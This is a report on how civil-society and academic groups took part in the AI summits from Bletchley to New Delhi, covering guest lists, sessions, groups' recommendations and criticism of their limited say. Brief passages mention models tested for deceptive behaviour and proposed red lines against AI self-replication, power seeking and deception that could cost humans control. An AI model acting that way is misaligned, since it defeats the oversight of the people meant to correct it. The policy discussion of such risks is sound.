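# Civil-society and academic groups inside the AI summits, and the case for taking part

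## Who was invited to each summit

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence that national governments have hosted since 2023. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. India's AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

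The summits' themes changed along with their titles. Bletchley dealt with the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Seoul kept safety and added innovation and inclusivity. By Paris, the host's emphasis had shifted to AI adoption and investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the talk in New Delhi as centred on "AI sovereignty" and the influence of middle powers.

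Each host admitted some universities and civil-society organisations alongside ministers and AI companies. Civil-society organisations are bodies that are neither government nor business, such as charities, campaign groups, trade unions and independent think tanks. The UK published short lists of the organisations that attended Bletchley and Seoul. France invited more than a thousand people and ran working groups beforehand, and India let in the general public.

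### The Bletchley list

Entry to Bletchley was by invitation. About a month beforehand, Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the summit's main planners, announced that there would be "around 100 attendees", split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. The venue was small and he wanted a focused meeting. He said the only companies admitted would be those building the most powerful models, as reported in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people attended over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

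The attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, dated the day before the opening, contains only organisations. Excluding the host, it has 120 entries: 46 under "academia and civil society", 40 from industry, 27 governments and 7 multilateral bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) also counted 40 from industry, of which 34 were technology companies and 20 were headquartered in the United States.

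On paper, then, academia and civil society formed the largest block at the summit. The heading was a loose one, however. Sorting its 46 entries by what each body is gives roughly this:

| Kind of body | Entries | Names on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 19 | Berkman Center (Harvard), Blavatnik School of Government, Columbia, ETH AI Center, Institute for Advanced Study, Liverpool John Moores, Mila, National University of Cordoba, National University of Singapore, Oxford Internet Institute, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, Stanford, Université de Montréal, University College Cork, Birmingham, California (Berkeley), Oxford, Southern California, Virginia |
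| Public bodies and academies | 8 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, African Commission on Human and People's Rights, Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Responsible AI UK, Royal Society, Technology Innovation Institute |
| NGOs, think tanks, funders and similar | 19 | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, RAND Corporation, Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI, Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for AI Safety, Alignment Research Center, Future of Life Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation, Real ML, Collective Intelligence Project, Cohere for AI, Partnership on AI, Open Philanthropy |

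None of them is a trade union. The 19 university entries come from 16 institutions, because Oxford has three and Stanford has two. Some of the public bodies are far from what most people would call civil society. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British state research funder, and the African Commission is an organ of the African Union. Only six of the 46 are based outside Europe and North America.

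On this sorting, civil society in the ordinary sense had 19 of the 120 entries, about one in six and fewer than half as many as industry. A strict reader could lower the total to 16 by excluding Cohere for AI, Open Philanthropy and Partnership on AI. Cohere for AI was the non-profit research arm of Cohere, a company with its own entry under industry, and Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker. Partnership on AI is a non-profit, but large technology companies founded it and it counts companies among its partners. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, nevertheless wrote in Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* that she was glad to be part of the "civil society contingent". A generous reader could raise the total to 22 by adding three groups that the UK listed under industry: the Omidyar Group, which is also a philanthropic body; Apollo Research, then a non-profit that tested models for deceptive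 behaviour; and the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

Each entry also usually represented very few people, since about 150 representatives from 120 organisations, plus the British hosts, is little more than one each. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), a joint statement that twelve invited groups and scholars issued on the first day, gives some idea of who represented the universities. Alondra Nelson signed with the Institute for Advanced Study as her affiliation, and Camille François with Columbia. Deborah Raji listed both Berkeley and the Mozilla Foundation, so two of the 46 entries may have been one person.

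### Two days, two sets of rooms

On the first day, which was the open one, delegates attended a plenary and then split into eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme divided these into two sets of four. The first set covered risks: misuse of frontier models, sudden jumps in capability, loss of human control, and the effects of AI on society, including elections, bias and inequality. The second covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do. Attendance at all eight was supposed to be "multi-disciplinary", so a campaigner could sit with a minister and a company's head of policy.

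The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries of the day show that people from the academia and civil society list chaired half of these tables. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the discussion of unpredictable advances, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford led the one on society. Finlay chaired the table on national policy, and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, chaired the one on international cooperation. Ministers from Canada, Singapore and the UK and the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired the other four, so no company executive chaired a table. Chairs had some influence, because the UK went over the main points of each discussion with its chair before publishing them. But the four chairs from the academia and civil society list came from a state academy, a university, a body with corporate partners and a think tank, and none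 came from a campaign group.

The second day was much smaller. According to the programme, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was due to gather "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while his technology secretary met her foreign counterparts separately. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) reports that Sunak's opening session was for governments and international bodies only. Companies, academia and civil society joined the next session, to discuss state-backed testing of AI models before release. China, which had taken part on the first day, was absent. The UK was now meeting countries "with shared values", a phrase from Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. British ministers chaired all the parallel meetings, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries for 2 November.

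The only figure for how many civil-society people were in Sunak's session with the companies comes from the press. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, "one of three civil society representatives at the summit table". Axios did not specify the day, but it quoted a speech she gave on 2 November to government leaders and AI executives. In that speech, published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak described herself as one of "woefully few" civil society voices in the room, so the figure of three almost certainly refers to the second day. Academics may have attended in addition to those three. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement on the outcome of the session lists ten companies and eleven governments, counting the European Union as one, but no civil-society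 bodies.

### Seoul

The Seoul summit was smaller than the one at Bletchley six months earlier, and the academic and civil-society group shrank more than any other. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participants list has 9 organisations in that group, half as many as the 18 from industry, along with 20 governments and 3 multilateral bodies. At Bletchley the group had outnumbered industry.

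Six organisations are on both lists:

- the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the effects of data and AI on society
- the Carnegie Endowment
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety
- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI
- Mila, the Quebec research institute

The newcomers were Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public testing of AI systems, and two Korean universities, Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Again there was no trade union. The Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi moved from the academia heading at Bletchley to the industry heading, which shows that the headings are only a rough guide.

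CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* says that Seoul "followed the same invitation list" as Bletchley. That is roughly true of governments, since 20 of the 28 at Bletchley (counting the UK) returned. It is not true of civil society and academia, where 40 of the 46 Bletchley entries are missing from the Seoul list. The Seoul list shows only participants, so some groups may have been invited and not attended, but so many absences are hard to explain by scheduling conflicts.

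Attendance at the Seoul summit also differed by session. The leaders met online on 21 May with a selection of companies that reported on their safety measures. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme lists civil society only at the ministers' session, held in person the next day. South Korea also held an AI Global Forum at the same site that day, with mostly the same participants.

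### Paris

France does not seem to have published a list of participants for the main event in Paris. The official statement, in the version posted by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), refers to participants from over 100 countries but gives only their categories: governments, international organisations, civil society, the private sector and researchers. The Paris participants therefore cannot be counted in the way that those at Bletchley can.

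The preparations are better documented. According to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, a steering committee of some 40 countries and international institutions, with representatives of academia, business and civil society, met five times and set general guidelines. Five working groups, also called contact groups, then had to develop the summit's outcomes. They covered the future of work, trust in AI, public interest AI, innovation and culture, and global governance. More than 700 people took part in the groups from summer 2024, and France published the groups' membership on the summit website. (The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) page puts the committee at some 30 countries and institutions and the groups at more than 800 people.) The organisers also held five meetings for civil society, attended by more than 500 organisations,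 and a public consultation drew several thousand contributions.

Civil society outnumbered business in at least two of the working groups. The group on trust in AI had some 50 civil-society organisations, around 30 companies and more than 20 states. The governance group, which met for seven months, was mainly governmental. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, reports that it had 29 states, 6 international organisations, 10 civil-society organisations and 7 technology companies. A small organisation without the standing to get a Bletchley invitation had a real chance of a seat in a working group, months before the leaders arrived.

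France invited "over a thousand" private-sector and civil-society representatives to the summit itself, a figure that does not separate the two groups. It chose them "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit", a vague criterion that left the choice with the host. On 10 February the Grand Palais hosted a forum of talks and panels for around 1,500 guests, according to The News International's *World and tech leaders grapple with AI challenges at Paris summit*. The next day heads of state and government held their plenary with "high-level guests" from business, civil society and international organisations. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) summarise the Paris arrangements as working groups of variable impact and restricted access to the main summit.

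Everyone else was limited to the side events that other organisations held around the summit. There were about 100 of them, and organisers could seek official recognition under a charter of the AI Action Summit. Holding a recognised side event associated a group with the summit but did not admit it to the Grand Palais.

### New Delhi

Alanoca and Okolo note that India's summit was the first in the series that was not invite-only. Okolo had attended the invite-only summit at Bletchley as one of the signatories.

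Organisations that wanted to do more than attend had several formal routes. Hickok and colleagues list government working groups, whose results went up on the IndiaAI website; expert engagement groups; and pre-summit events organised by other bodies and accredited by India. Civil-society groups could also get their own sessions accredited, some on the main programme and some as satellite events. Hickok and her co-authors used this route themselves when their two organisations, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, held a side event for more than 400 people from academia, civil society, companies and government.

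The recorded attendance in New Delhi was 600,000. Alanoca and Okolo set this beside more than 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, but the three figures measure different things. Bletchley's 100 was a planned limit on invited delegates to a closed meeting, and the actual number was nearer 150. New Delhi's total includes members of the public at an event that anyone could attend. A comparable figure for Bletchley would include the audiences of the AI Fringe, the programme of public events that ran alongside it, and one for Paris would include the visitors to its hundred side events. The Indian figure also has no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the 600,000 belonged to civil society or a university, or whether someone who came on four days was counted once or four times.

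The day Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, spoke to heads of state and senior executives would be a closer match for Bletchley's second day. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society was not admitted that day.

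## Why invited groups took part and what they asked for

Civil society had little access to the leaders' sessions at any of the summits. Many groups accepted their invitations anyway, and some published what they hoped to achieve. Their approach, inside engagement, was to try to influence a summit by attending it, advising its hosts and sending them recommendations.

The strongest argument for taking part was roughly that governments would hold these summits, and AI companies would attend, whatever civil society did. Many officials were new to the subject, and their first agreements would shape later ones. If independent groups stayed away, officials would learn about AI mainly from the firms that sell it. The groups stated most of this argument, though rarely all in one place, and their conduct suggests the rest.

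### Reasons for going

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the most open about officials' lack of expertise. About seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, it addressed *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) to Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary. FLI wrote that many government officials were unfamiliar with AI safety, so independent experts should explain the risks to them. It also suggested twelve specialists for the preparatory meetings and later working groups. Two of them worked at AI companies, Google DeepMind and Inflection AI, which suggests how much of the relevant expertise the industry already employed.

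Concordia AI's conduct in Seoul suggests that it went for the same reason, though it did not say so. According to Concordia AI, its chief executive, Brian Tse, said in a speech to the ministers' session that at least one major government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were doing safety testing for threats such as cyberattacks. Ministers from other countries may not have known much about that work.

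Several groups asked for independent voices alongside the companies. FLI asked the UK to "carefully balance" private-sector views with those of experts from academia and civil society. An invitee speaking in GZERO Media's *Rishi Sunak's first-ever UK AI Safety Summit* complained that governments had relied heavily on chief executives in earlier meetings about AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute went further in her speech on the second day, telling the leaders and executives that the discussion should include many perspectives but that people who represent "public, not private, interests" should drive it.

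The evidence that groups went in order to speak directly to powerful people is more indirect. Helen Margetts, a political scientist at the Oxford Internet Institute, had low expectations because of the summit's narrow focus. After the event, in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* (Margetts, 2023), she said that the delegates' seniority allowed one-to-one conversations that advanced collaborations between policymakers, firms and civil society. She also felt that she had many perspectives to represent as "one of the very few academics" there, although the UK's list included many universities. Kak never said that she went to confront the executives in person, but she chose to speak about corporate power when they were in front of her.

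Timing mattered too. FLI wanted Bletchley to be "the start of a process, rather than a one-off event" and supplied a plan for the following months. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) warned the British government that a narrow definition of safety would constrain international rules at a "nascent stage". The British Academy's actions suggest that it also wanted to shape the process. It held a private roundtable with the UK's technology department on 12 October 2023, one of four official events meant to inform planning for the summit, according to its *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*.

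Some invited groups also worked outside the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Responsible AI UK, both on the Bletchley list, helped edit the report of the AI Fringe. Connected by Data, a non-profit, was another of its editors. According to the TUC, the British trade union federation, Connected by Data had helped coordinate the open letter criticising the summit's guest list.

### The Future of Life Institute's recommendations

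In March 2023 FLI published an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. FLI mentioned the letter in its Bletchley paper but did not ask the summit for a pause, perhaps because few governments would have agreed to one. Its three aims were for the summit to establish a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks were, make clear that some solutions had to be global, and accept the need for urgent government intervention, "including hard law where appropriate".

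FLI also drafted a declaration for governments to sign. They would agree to:

- meet again in six months, and every six months after that
- spend more public money on AI safety research
- write national AI safety strategies, with mandatory audits of potentially dangerous systems before deployment by independent third parties
- set up a working group to design a global agency for advanced AI
- encourage leading companies to share information with the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, the government team then studying the most capable models.

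The audits, the most demanding item, would check whether a system had dangerous capabilities, whether people could control it and whether it showed "ethical alignment". If it failed, the government would prohibit its deployment. Monitoring would continue after release, and a company would have to withdraw a system at once if it showed unacceptably dangerous behaviour. FLI also wanted earlier controls, with governments tracking large concentrations of AI chips and licensing large training runs, the computing-intensive process that produces a new model. Governments would also restrict open-source release of models above certain capability thresholds, because malicious users could adapt them.

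The global agency would identify risks, promote agreement on standards and help with enforcement. FLI wanted the agency's design ready for discussion at the next summit. It suggested holding that summit in May 2024 and proposed that the UK act as temporary secretariat.

FLI asked the UK to invite China and other major AI powers to the summit, and to have companies submit their safety plans in advance so that other governments could examine them. It wanted autonomous weapons left off the agenda because a treaty process was emerging elsewhere and too many topics could slow progress on civilian AI. One of its three proposed sessions would have covered present harms, including Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which governments used automated systems to pursue people for money, often wrongly. The other two were about catastrophic risks from accidents and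 from misuse.

FLI took a shorter list of requests to Seoul. In *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, Bello (2024) thanked the organisers for inviting FLI and called for compatible binding rules and credible external evaluations. Several countries had by then set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and FLI's main request was that these institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator.

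The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) four days before the Paris summit, as the final version of advice it had first sent the previous November. The biggest addition was a call for red lines, meaning AI behaviours and capabilities that countries would agree not to tolerate. FLI was not quite consistent about what the red lines should cover. One passage named three: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking and deception, all of which could contribute to humans losing control of AI. The advice to France listed five, adding help with developing weapons and cyberattacks.

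Tse had already raised the idea in his speech at Seoul. He asked ministers to agree on red lines, run continuous international tests for early signs that a system was approaching one, and prepare shared responses in case it did. Those responses could include mandatory human oversight until developers had proved a system safe. He cited a meeting in Beijing where the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had agreed on five red lines, almost certainly the five that FLI later listed.

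FLI also asked France to persuade leading companies to commit to independent verification of their systems. This was a softer request than its 2023 call for mandatory audits, although FLI still wanted countries outside the European Union to turn the voluntary promises companies had made at Seoul into law. It also wanted the companies that had made those promises to publish their safety frameworks before the summit, whereas in 2023 it had asked only that other governments see the plans.

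FLI proposed two tracks for future summits. One would deal with the governance of general-purpose AI and mainly involve countries with critical AI capabilities and the major companies operating in them. The other would explore wider public-interest uses. A smaller group might find it easier to agree on rules for dangerous systems. But FLI did not mention civil society in describing either track, and the governance track would have included companies alongside the governments that were supposed to regulate them. That fits poorly with the same paper's request that France include academics and civil society to limit conflicts of interest and avoid "safety washing", or making AI look safer than it is.

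When the summit ended, FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, called its declaration weak and said the next summit had to "reset the conversation" (Euronews, 2025).

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations

Davies and Birtwistle published their advice three days before FLI's Bletchley paper, and their first concern was what "AI safety" meant. They sorted harms into four groups:

- accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or discrimination in sifting job applications
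- misuse, such as deliberate misinformation
- harms from the supply chain, such as poor working conditions and environmental damage
- structural harms, such as a few companies gaining too much economic power.

They argued that all four could reasonably count as safety, just as safety in food or medicine covers more than disasters. A definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice leave every existing AI system outside international governance, even though these systems were already causing significant harm.

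Davies and Birtwistle also objected to frontier AI as the summit's main subject. They thought it was a poor target for regulation because there was no agreed test for whether a model was at the frontier, and the frontier moves as models improve. More fundamentally, they argued that risk depends on where and how people use a system as well as on its capabilities. A fairly simple system can do unexpected damage in a new setting, particularly if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people it affects.

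Deepfake pornography mostly harms women, and poor labour practices in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-income workers in the Global South. The people affected should therefore have a say, because a summit without them could misjudge which harms matter most. Davies and Birtwistle wanted consumer groups, trade unions and organisations representing marginalised people at the summit and in any later institutions, possibly with a formal role in setting or scrutinising policy. They acknowledged that many would say existing models for such a role give civil society too little power.

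The groups accepted voluntary commitments from companies as a first step toward enforcement, provided that governments quickly made those commitments mandatory. Contracts with developers could be used until then, with a clear path to legislation and strong penalties.

By the Seoul summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute had lost patience with the voluntary stage. Its *Safety first?* (2024), published the week before, argued that the UK AI Safety Institute's tests could not establish whether models were safe in real use. The paper drew on conversations with dozens of people working on such tests and gave three reasons. Developers can make a model look better by training it on the test questions. Small changes after a test can alter how a model behaves, so the version the public uses may differ from the one officials examined. And a test of a model reveals little about a product built on it, because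 safety also depends on the users and the setting.

The voluntary arrangement was also starting to fail. The institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK the early access to their latest models that it had requested. It now asked for laws that would compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation, and would let regulators block a release. It compared this to medicines, which companies need approval to sell. After the companies made their promises at Seoul, the institute's interim director, Francine Bennett, still found it "problematic" that they were deciding for themselves what was dangerous and what to do about it, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

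The institute's reaction to Paris was more mixed. UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025) reports that the institute complained that the declaration lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits and any means of holding companies accountable for harm. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, the institute's director, Gaia Marcus, saw more promise in a coalition on sustainable AI and a foundation for public-interest AI. She supported the foundation provided it had enough backing and stayed independent.

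### Statements from inside Bletchley

People who had accepted an invitation issued the communique of 1 November 2023 as a protest. Seven of its twelve signatories were organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The other five, Alondra Nelson, Camille François, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake, were scholars who signed in their own names.

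They wanted governments to regulate the full range of AI risks, starting with harms people were already suffering. Their examples included automated decisions about welfare benefits and software that influences workers' pay. According to the text published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, governments should first enforce existing laws and then add new ones. The new laws would require independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, establish legal liability and redress, and let regulators impose sanctions.

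The signatories also set three priorities for any new institute or international effort. It should study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and ask whether a task needs AI at all. Its research should be independent of industry, because companies could not "mark their own homework". Gaps in knowledge should not delay basic protections such as mandatory transparency and testing.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) acknowledges that its signatories could not represent all the communities that AI affects. The UK had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, so the signatories offered "the perspectives of a limited few". They came from the UK and the United States, and they asked for more voices, particularly from outside the Global North.

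Kak, whose institute had signed, developed the point about industry the next day. She argued that a few companies already controlled most of the data, computing power, talent and capital behind AI, and that the summit's assumptions would strengthen them. If everyone accepts that better AI means bigger models, demand grows for resources that few firms can supply. Her examples were Nvidia in chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing. She said that depending on these companies creates single points of failure in the financial system, deepens global inequality and gives them too much influence over democratic institutions.

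Kak also called the voluntary testing agreement that Sunak had just announced welcome but "fragile", because companies had little incentive to act against their own commercial interests. She said evaluators would need enough money, legal protection and access to the models, and a bad result would need enforceable consequences. She wanted to know what would happen to the systems already on the market.

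Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI gave a warmer account. She was impressed that governments that seldom attend such meetings took part, and she reported that the roundtable she chaired on national policy rejected a choice between regulation and innovation, or between present and future harms. The UK government's summary of the discussion similarly records the view that regulation can drive innovation, for example through product safety laws. Writing on behalf of Partnership on AI, Finlay called including civil society "the smart thing to do", but she gave no example of a contribution that had changed the discussion. She also planned to press for outside oversight of the summit's commitments. She hoped that a $200 million philanthropic programme, which US vice-president Kamala Harris had announced that week, would help civil society groups do this work.

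AI Now's directors still went to Paris as delegates in 2025, but by then they had doubts about what a summit could achieve. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they said that companies and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in private conversations elsewhere. They supported France's plans for public-interest AI but thought a ground-up agenda would grow best "outside the confines of the Summit".

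### Different fears, similar remedies

The invited groups disagreed most about which dangers should come first. FLI and Concordia AI prioritised catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now put more weight on harms that people could already document, and they worried that discussion of frontier AI would draw attention away from these. The groups also disagreed about what counted as "existential". Kak borrowed Harris's argument that a false imprisonment caused by facial recognition is existential for the person imprisoned. Jean Innes, head of the Alan Turing Institute, told a Chatham House panel a week before Bletchley that too much concern about risk could stop people from using AI at all.

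The division was not clean. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, signed the communique, and FLI had put one of the centre's staff on its list of recommended experts. FLI did not sign, but its Paris paper mentions grants it had made for research on reducing the concentration of power in the AI industry, Kak's main subject.

The groups were much closer on remedies. At the Chatham House event, Bengio, who was there chiefly to explain the dangers of frontier AI, called for registration and licensing of the largest models, with independent auditors and civil society helping to oversee them. Bennett thought the summit's focus was "a bit too narrow", but said that she and Bengio would probably want many of the same outcomes. The documents support this, since FLI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the communique's signatories all asked for legally binding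 rules on companies and for testing that the companies did not control. FLI in 2023 and the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 also wanted governments to be able to stop the release of an unsafe system.

They meant somewhat different things by testing, however. FLI's audits would look mainly for dangerous capabilities in powerful models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted sector regulators to examine finished products where people use them, including products well behind the frontier. A government could therefore give FLI much of what it wanted by testing a few models from a few companies, and still leave out most of the systems that worried the communique's signatories. The groups also differed on open models. FLI wanted to restrict the most capable ones, while AI Now supported France's efforts to build an open, decentralised alternative to the large companies.

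## The criticism that civil society had too few seats and too little say

Critics of the AI summits often complained at once that civil society had too few places, that those places were away from where decisions were made, and that the groups that attended lent legitimacy to events that companies dominated. A host can fix the shortage of places by inviting more groups, but this does not give those groups more say in the decisions. If attendance does lend legitimacy, inviting more groups also makes the third problem worse.

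### Too few places

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated the letter. They were the TUC, whose 48 member unions had 5.5 million members, Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists many of the signatories, including American, European and international trade union confederations and human rights organisations such as Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* also lists members of the House of Lords. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed too, although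 both had places at the summit.

The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and that its involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They called it a closed-door event that focused too much on speculation about frontier systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They said algorithms were already getting people fired, lenders were profiling applicants by postcode, and police were using discredited tools to predict crime. The signatories wanted the people most exposed to such harms to have a "powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

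When they objected to the guest list, they were therefore partly objecting to the meeting's subject. A meeting about frontier models needs the few companies that build them. No trade unions were on the list, but they would have been needed if the subject had been automated hiring and firing.

The claim that companies dominated Bletchley is harder to support with numbers, because academia and civil society had more entries on the official list than industry. Industry outnumbered them only at Seoul, by two to one. The argument that companies dominated Bletchley has to rest on the choice of subject and on who attended the smaller meetings.

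The organisers' main defence was a lack of space. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, wrote that the small venue meant "very tough decisions about invitations". Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, and he denied that leaving them out was an attempt to "pull up the drawbridge". According to UKTN, he said the aim was proper scrutiny of the companies whose systems might be dangerous. On this account, the larger industry presence was not a favour to the companies, because they were there to answer questions.

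The size of the venue explains why there were few guests, but not how the organisers divided the places. If Clifford's rough four-way split meant equal groups, each would have had about 30 of the 120 entries, but industry had 40 and civil society about 19.

The UK also pointed to its consultation. In a summary dated the day after the open letter, the government acknowledged that attendance was limited and described 24 preparatory events, most with ministers present. The hundreds of people and organisations who took part raised several of the letter's concerns, including bias, job losses and monopoly power. However, the government's six partners for this work included no unions or campaign groups. They were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and two business networks, techUK and the Founders Forum. The government had also published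 its five objectives for the summit before it asked for these views, so participants could comment on the agenda but had little chance to set it.

The other outlet was the AI Fringe, a series of public events held in London and around the UK from 30 October to 3 November. Its organisers wanted to include communities that such discussions had historically left out. The Fringe widened the conversation, but it was separate from the summit and began only two days before it, too late to affect what the delegates would discuss. Six groups later contributed to the civil-society chapter of the AI Fringe report, which still describes an "absence of public and civil society voices in AI policy decision-making". The People's Panel on AI, a citizens' jury that reviewed both the Fringe and the summit's outcomes, recommended a system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making".

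France consulted far more organisations before the Paris summit, but the complaints continued. As the summit began, Damini Satija of Amnesty International (2025) called the participation of civil society and human rights activists in the main agenda "wholly inadequate". She also said the organisers had not supported advocates who needed visas to enter France. The lack of support mattered most for people from the Global Majority, a term for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere that are home to most of the world's population.

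Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, attended the main summit, as did some of its partners, particularly those from the EU. Though it welcomed Current AI, the new foundation for public-interest AI, its *AI Action Summit* (2025) complained that the organisers had invited few civil-society groups to the official event, especially from the Global Majority, and had apparently given technology companies priority on stage.

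The French government's much larger figures do not contradict this, because they mostly cover the preparations, while Access Now was writing about the summit itself.

### Places in the wrong rooms

Kak and Myers West of AI Now argued that companies and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in private. If they were right, even a generous share of the seats in Paris would have gained civil society little. They gave no examples of these private conversations, which are hard to document, but they thought the effects showed in the programme, where most of the solutions offered to workers involved reskilling and adapting. They wanted workers and their representatives to have a decisive say in whether and how employers use AI.

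In New Delhi the organisers excluded civil society entirely from the leaders' day, which had the most powerful audience. They could do this because the host controlled access. Hickok and colleagues, whose own side event had official recognition, wrote that the terms of civil society's inclusion "weren’t negotiated; they were granted".

A month earlier, in an essay on the coming summit, the AI Now Institute had described this as the normal pattern, saying that every summit set aside its second day for closed talks between governments and industry. Not every summit fit this description exactly, since the leaders at Seoul met on the first day and the leaders' plenary in Paris included some guests from civil society. But at the other summits, civil society had few or no places in the leaders' sessions.

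The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, examined who organised 793 public events in the rest of the New Delhi programme. Its founding director, Gupta (2026), reported the results in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*. Government bodies were involved in organising about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. If those shares do not overlap, everyone else organised about 200 events.

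These figures are a rough guide. Gupta does not explain how the analysis treated events with several organisers, and he seems to have counted some academic institutions with the government. His article came out the day before the summit opened, so it describes the planned programme. It also covers organisers, not speakers, and a ministry's event could easily have had a campaigner on the panel. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, credits the analysis to the foundation and draws the same conclusion from it, but gives no further detail about the method.

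Apart from the count, Gupta observed that the programme had a "CEO Roundtable" and a "Leaders' Plenary" but no session of similar standing for civil society. In what he called a "rough" keyword search, he found words such as "innovation" and "growth" throughout the agenda, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries. Titles are weak evidence of what people said in the sessions, but they indicate what the organisers wanted to advertise.

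Alanoca and Okolo give an example of speakers who got onto the official programme but were given a poor slot. The summit's only all-women panel, which included Karen Hao, author of the critical book *Empire of AI*, was held in a far-off room in the last session of the last day. One bad slot among hundreds could be chance, although they saw it as typical.

Hickok and colleagues call the general pattern a "participation paradox". Hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak at sessions and on panels, but still largely exclude it from setting agendas and making decisions. A host can easily add speaking slots by opening another room, but giving outsiders influence over a declaration is much harder because it means sharing control of the result.

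TheSUMMITS' structure makes this worse, because they have no permanent secretariat and each host designs its own process. Hickok and her co-authors found no defined route for civil society's points to reach the final text, and no standard method for collecting and summarising contributions. Groups often find out late how they can take part, when the agenda may already be fixed. They also have to learn a new system each time, which favours organisations with the staff to do so.

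The Global Network Initiative, where two of the four co-authors work, did somewhat better than the paradox would suggest. It reports that it pressed the Indian government from March 2025 to February 2026 to make room for civil society and academics, and that this contributed to greater openness. It also contributed to two of the summit's expert groups. But most small organisations could not manage nearly a year of work with one host.

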